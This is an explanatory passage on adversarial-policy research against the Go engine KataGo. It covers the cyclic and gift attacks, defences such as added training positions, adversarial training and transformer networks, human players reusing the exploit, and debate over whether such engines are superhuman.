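Search can make up for the network's misjgment of a position if it reads far enough ahead to reach the capture. A shorter search stops at positions that the same network also misjudges. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur (6 dan) on the team, identified KataGo's last winning chance in each of ten games it had lost with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of those positions. But adversaries trained against deeper search used traps that took more moves to end in a capture. The average number of moves between KataGo's last chance and the capture was 6.4 in a sample of games at low search and 8.4 in a sample at 10 million visits. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at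 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion.

The adversary's win rate falls as KataGo searches more, from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 72% at 10 million, a setting that takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but even at the low end KataGo would lose more often than it won.

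### Other engines and human attackers

Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other engines at settings they expected to be superhuman. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low partly because the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, and these engines play differently from KataGo. But the best humans almost never beat such engines, so even these rates are remarkable for a program that plays so badly.

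People were better than the adversary at transferring the attack to other bots. After studying the adversary's games, Pelrine played without computer help against JBXKata005, which ran a customised KataGo and was the strongest bot available on KGS. He won 14 of 15 games. In the game he lost, he captured the ring as usual, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win, according to the team's page *Human games*.

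Pelrine then gave the same bot head starts of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. A professional given nine stones would be practically certain to beat any opponent, human or machine. In Seoul, Shin Jin-seo received two extra stones. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero when it used 4,096.

His method follows the adversary's. He sets up a small group for the engine to surround, loosely encircles the ring of stones the engine places around it, and completes the encirclement before the engine defends. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In a game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, the inner group was in place by move 36, he had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

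The human wins settle some doubts about the computer's results. The engine resigned in all four games illustrated in the paper, so those wins didn't depend on scoring rules. Pelrine had no access to the engines' networks during play. His games also differed from one another, so he didn't need an exact sequence of moves. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. Many professionals had practised with KataGo since its release, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

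### A novice beats the program that beats KataGo

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, played the cyclic adversary once with each colour and won by 36½ and 65½ points. He also played the pass adversary twice and won by more than 250 points each time. The team then ran the cyclic adversary for a month on the Go server KGS, where anyone could challenge it. It played over 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade.

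The results therefore form a loop in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, and a novice beats the adversary. One weakness in the last result is that the adversary used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' replies, and so had a poor model of them. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much, because the adversary often fails even against other versions of KataGo. The adversary played both KataGo and people directly, so the loop doesn't depend on a chain of estimated ratings.

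Wang and colleagues contrast this finding with a 2020 paper by Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues, which argued that results in games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger. That may hold among players who are all strong. But the cyclic adversary is weak by any ordinary standard, and KataGo still lost to it despite being strong against good players.

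## Whether the weakness can be trained away and whether such engines are superhuman

David Wu, KataGo's developer, began trying to train the cyclic weakness away in December 2022, the month Wang's team disclosed it. He started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions that already had a ring of stones on the board, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other kinds of rings. This greatly increased KataGo's exposure to such positions, since Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. He gave that estimate in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post from February 2023.

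Later versions of KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further against the May 2023 version, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: Wu's added positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of network. Several of the researchers had worked on the original attack, and the team reused that attack's method to train new adversaries against each defended engine. The table's last column gives the computing used to train the attacker, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of that used to train the engine.

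| Engine | Visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, added positions | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, added positions | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| the same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, added positions | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| the same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
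| the same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wu could defend KataGo against any particular adversary fairly quickly. One adversary had won 65% of its games against the December version. In February 2024 he added positions from that adversary to KataGo's training, and it won 3% of its games against the May 2024 version. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which forms larger, more oblong rings and won 75% of its games against the May version. This took 293 more V100 days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo, because they started from an adversary that could already build rings. The new adversary's win rate was still rising when they stopped training. They didn't attack the larger and stronger networks that the KataGo project began to release that May.

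One adversary beat the December 2023 version without a ring. Tseng and colleagues call its method the gift attack, and it depends on superko, a rule that forbids moves that repeat an earlier whole-board position. KataGo needlessly adds a stone next to one of its own, and the adversary captures the pair with a single stone. KataGo needs to capture that stone, but superko forbids it because the board would return to its position before KataGo added its stone. A dead group of the adversary's stones then comes back to life, and KataGo's position collapses. The adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, although Tseng and colleagues consider that version superhuman at 64 visits or more.

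KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives a map of the moves those rules forbid. Wu found that changing the version of the rule didn't change the network's predictions in these positions. The version almost never matters, and similar shapes are harmless in ordinary games, so his best guess is that the network never learned the exception. The trap is only two or three moves deep, so more search corrects this mistake more easily than the cyclic one. After Wu added gift positions to KataGo's training, the adversary won none of 200 games.

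For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo on a mixture of self-play and games against the latest adversary, with the adversary's games making up 18%, and then trained the adversary against the hardened KataGo. Each hardened version soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained on, and it stayed resistant to the earlier ones. But the last adversary won 42% of games against the last version at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, which never met the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the training made KataGo harder to attack.

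Tseng and colleagues used a vision transformer to test Wu's explanation that KataGo miscounts the liberties of a ring. KataGo and its main rivals use convolutional networks, which pass information only between neighbouring points, whereas a transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly. Wu had said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. The team trained theirs by self-play and estimated that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals. An adversary beat it in 78% of games when it used 65,536 visits, and even the original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% when it used 512. The attack took far more computing than training the transformer did, because the transformer's training was short. The test therefore gives little indication of how much computing an attack on a fully trained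 transformer would need, but it shows that convolution is not the only cause of the weakness.

A network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers has done better, in an easier test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) alternated the two kinds of layer and compared the result with a purely convolutional network, training both on a million games between strong amateurs. Each network then played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions taken from that adversary's games against KataGo, all with a ring already on the board. The convolutional network lost 70% of its 720 games and the mixed network lost 24%. The mixed network also scored 60.9% against four small KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network, so its extra resistance didn't make it weaker in ordinary play.

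But Ju and colleagues used only the original adversary. Wu's added positions had also stopped that adversary but failed against a retrained one. Tseng and colleagues had suggested self-play as a likely remaining cause, but Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from human games and still lost most of the time. Large rings are rare in human games too, so the shortage of examples may matter more than who played the games.

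KataGo gained support for transformer networks in 2026, and its developers describe them as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. Nobody appears to have published an attack trained against these networks. The tests from 2024 and 2025 don't establish how they would fare, because the transformer that Tseng and colleagues beat had far less training, and nobody retrained an adversary against the mixed network.

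### Why each fix covers so little

A person who knows how to answer one cyclic attack almost certainly knows how to answer the rest in the same way, by capturing the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. KataGo seems to learn the cases separately, so an adversary needs to find only one that it misjudges. Rings differ in size, in whether they contain a safe empty point, in how many liberties each group has, and in whether the group inside is alive. Wu argues that the number of combinations is enormous, and that what KataGo learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough to fights around a ring.

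Attacking a Go engine takes more compute than repairing any one weakness. Over the nine rounds, the attacks took 5,114 V100 GPU-days and the defences 282, a ratio of 18 to 1. Tseng and colleagues conclude that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect an engine fully, but they would need a way to produce varied attacks with much less compute. They also suggest training with a population of different opponents, which might reveal strategies like the cyclic attack before anyone uses them, or letting the engine keep learning while it is under attack.

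### Average strength and worst-case strength

If the original adversary were rated only on its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, its 97.3% score would imply a lead of about 620 points over KataGo and a rating above 5,100 on the scale that Wang and colleagues used. By the Elo formula, Shin Jin-seo could then expect to beat it at most about once in 1,500 games, even though novices beat it.

Elo ratings measure average strength and exploitability measures worst-case strength, so training can improve one while harming the other. After the nine rounds of training, KataGo lost 66% of its games against the version from before those rounds when both used 4,096 visits, a deficit of about 115 Elo points. A rating list of ordinary engines would therefore rank the hardened version lower, even though the original adversary rarely beats it and beats the older version almost every time.

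A formula that gives each player several numbers could describe that loop once somebody had played the games, but it couldn't predict a loss to an opponent that didn't exist yet. Suppose a tester had rated the May 2024 version of KataGo in a pool that included the two adversaries that had beaten its December predecessor. One won 3% of its games against the May version and the other won none, so the engine would have appeared to have hardly any weakness under any formula. The adversary that won 75% of its games would have been missing from the data until someone trained it.

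Exploitability covers opponents that don't exist yet, but the lower bounds on it are weak for some of the defended engines. If each side plays both colours equally often, a 75% win rate against an engine implies an exploitability of at least 0.5, while 56% implies only 0.12 or more. A 42% win rate gives no useful bound, because a copy of the engine would win half the games. The 42% is remarkable because the player that achieved it was otherwise so weak and took only about a quarter as much computing to train as the engine.

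Tseng and colleagues therefore also propose measuring the least computing needed to train an opponent that wins a chosen share of games without using more search than the engine. An experiment can only put an upper limit on this amount, since another attack may need less. By this measure, the added positions had not clearly improved KataGo by May 2024. The attacker still used about a tenth as much computing as the engine, though it won 75% of games instead of 97%.

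### Whether loops disappear among stronger players

In 2020, Czarnecki and colleagues argued that stronger players' results are more transitive. They pictured a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of ways to play at that level that beat one another in loops. The top is widest at intermediate skill, where players have many strengths and blind spots, and narrows towards perfect play. They proved that a broad class of idealised games has this shape and looked for it in nine real games.

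Czarnecki's claim is about loops among players at the same level, so the loop through KataGo, the novice and the adversary is not a counterexample. The nine rounds of training produced another loop, in which the old KataGo beats the hardened one, the hardened one beats the original adversary, and the adversary beats the old KataGo. Only two of these players are strong against ordinary opponents, and a counterexample would need all three to be.

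Whether the claim holds also depends on what height in the spinning top measures. If height measures closeness to perfect play, KataGo is lower than its rating suggests, because a perfect player could not lose 97% of its games to anybody, and its losses don't contradict the claim. If height measures average results, KataGo is near the top and loses to a player near the bottom, so greater height doesn't guarantee a win over the players below. Under either definition, the spinning top doesn't show that an engine with a very high rating is safe from weak opponents.

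### What "superhuman" should mean

Ke Jie, who lost all three of his games to AlphaGo in 2017, said in August 2026 that people could now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be stupid. He told livestream viewers that the method relied on a bug and had nothing to do with real strength, 三言财经 reported in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式：“装弱智”* (2026). He said that when a person plays messy, senseless-looking moves, the program follows along and loses even with a nine-stone head start, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known this. The report describes no game in which he used the method himself, but the nine-stone claim matches Kellin Pelrine's result against a KataGo bot in 2023. The claim about AlphaGo is plausible, since public engines with the same basic design have the weakness, but DeepMind never released AlphaGo for anyone to try.

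*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that an engine may not deserve to be called superhuman if strong amateurs can beat it whenever they like. It treats the match score as decisive. Players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and the score is the same whether that knowledge came from a book, a friend or a computer. Someone who used an engine to find a weakness in one of Magnus Carlsen's favourite openings, and won with it, would still have beaten Carlsen.

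A commenter objected that Wang's team had done far more than prepare an opening. A program that could query an unchanging simulation of Carlsen millions of times might find a way to beat him too, and it would be doubtful whether a person who then used that method had beaten Carlsen. On this view, the attack wouldn't show that KataGo falls short of people, because an unchanging human might be exploitable in the same way.

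The author replied that nobody could memorise millions of lines of play, so a person could learn from the program only ideas that they understood and could use on many different boards. The author argued that skill at chess consists of applying such ideas. The author also expected that only another top grandmaster could exploit a flaw in Carlsen, while KataGo loses to a program that beginners beat. However, the author conceded that if the program had found two opening moves that gave Carlsen a stroke, playing them wouldn't count as beating him.

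Pelrine's wins support the first part of this reply, because he won in varied games without help during play. The second part is a guess, since nobody can freeze a grandmaster and run the experiment. A real grandmaster would start to suspect something after losing a few games to the same trick, whereas an attacker can keep using the same trick on KataGo until its developers retrain the network. This is a weakness of engines as people now use them, but the comparison with a frozen human leaves it out.

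Others still call the engines superhuman in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues called KataGo superhuman in the title of the paper that reported its defeats, meaning that its rating was above that of the best human player. Another commenter on the LessWrong post described the version that Pelrine beat as "strongly superhuman unless exploited by someone who knows its weakness". Even researchers who study the attack use the word inconsistently. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research institute FAR.AI's work on defences, calls Go engines "supposedly superhuman" in one sentence and "far superhuman" in the next. It also says that the vision transformer reached superhuman levels, while the research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, puts it just below that level at 32,768 visits.

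Tseng and colleagues offer a stricter standard, which they call human robustness. It supposes an observer who knows everything about a game and can hand some of the engine's moves to a person of ordinary skill, who doesn't know how the game will continue. The engine fails if there is any point at which that person would consistently and deliberately do much better than the engine. In Go, this means winning a game that the engine would have lost. The person only has to avoid the engine's blunder and doesn't have to be able to beat the engine.

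Each condition keeps an engine from failing the test too easily. "Consistently" rules out lucky guesses, and "deliberately" rules out a beginner who wastes moves capturing dead stones and happens to remove the ones an adversary would have needed later. The standard must also specify which opponents it covers, because otherwise one could invent an opponent that plays brilliantly against the engine and resigns as soon as a person takes over. Replacing the ordinary player with a professional or a world champion can make the test harder.

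None of the defended engines passes even the easiest version of the test. An amateur can defend against the attacks almost every time, by capturing the group inside the ring or by declining to give away the two stones. The observer gives the person a considerable advantage by choosing when to step in, and human champions have also made blunders that an amateur would have avoided. But an opponent usually can't make a champion repeat one on demand. Proving that an engine passes would be much harder than proving that it fails, because one new adversary is enough to overturn a pass.
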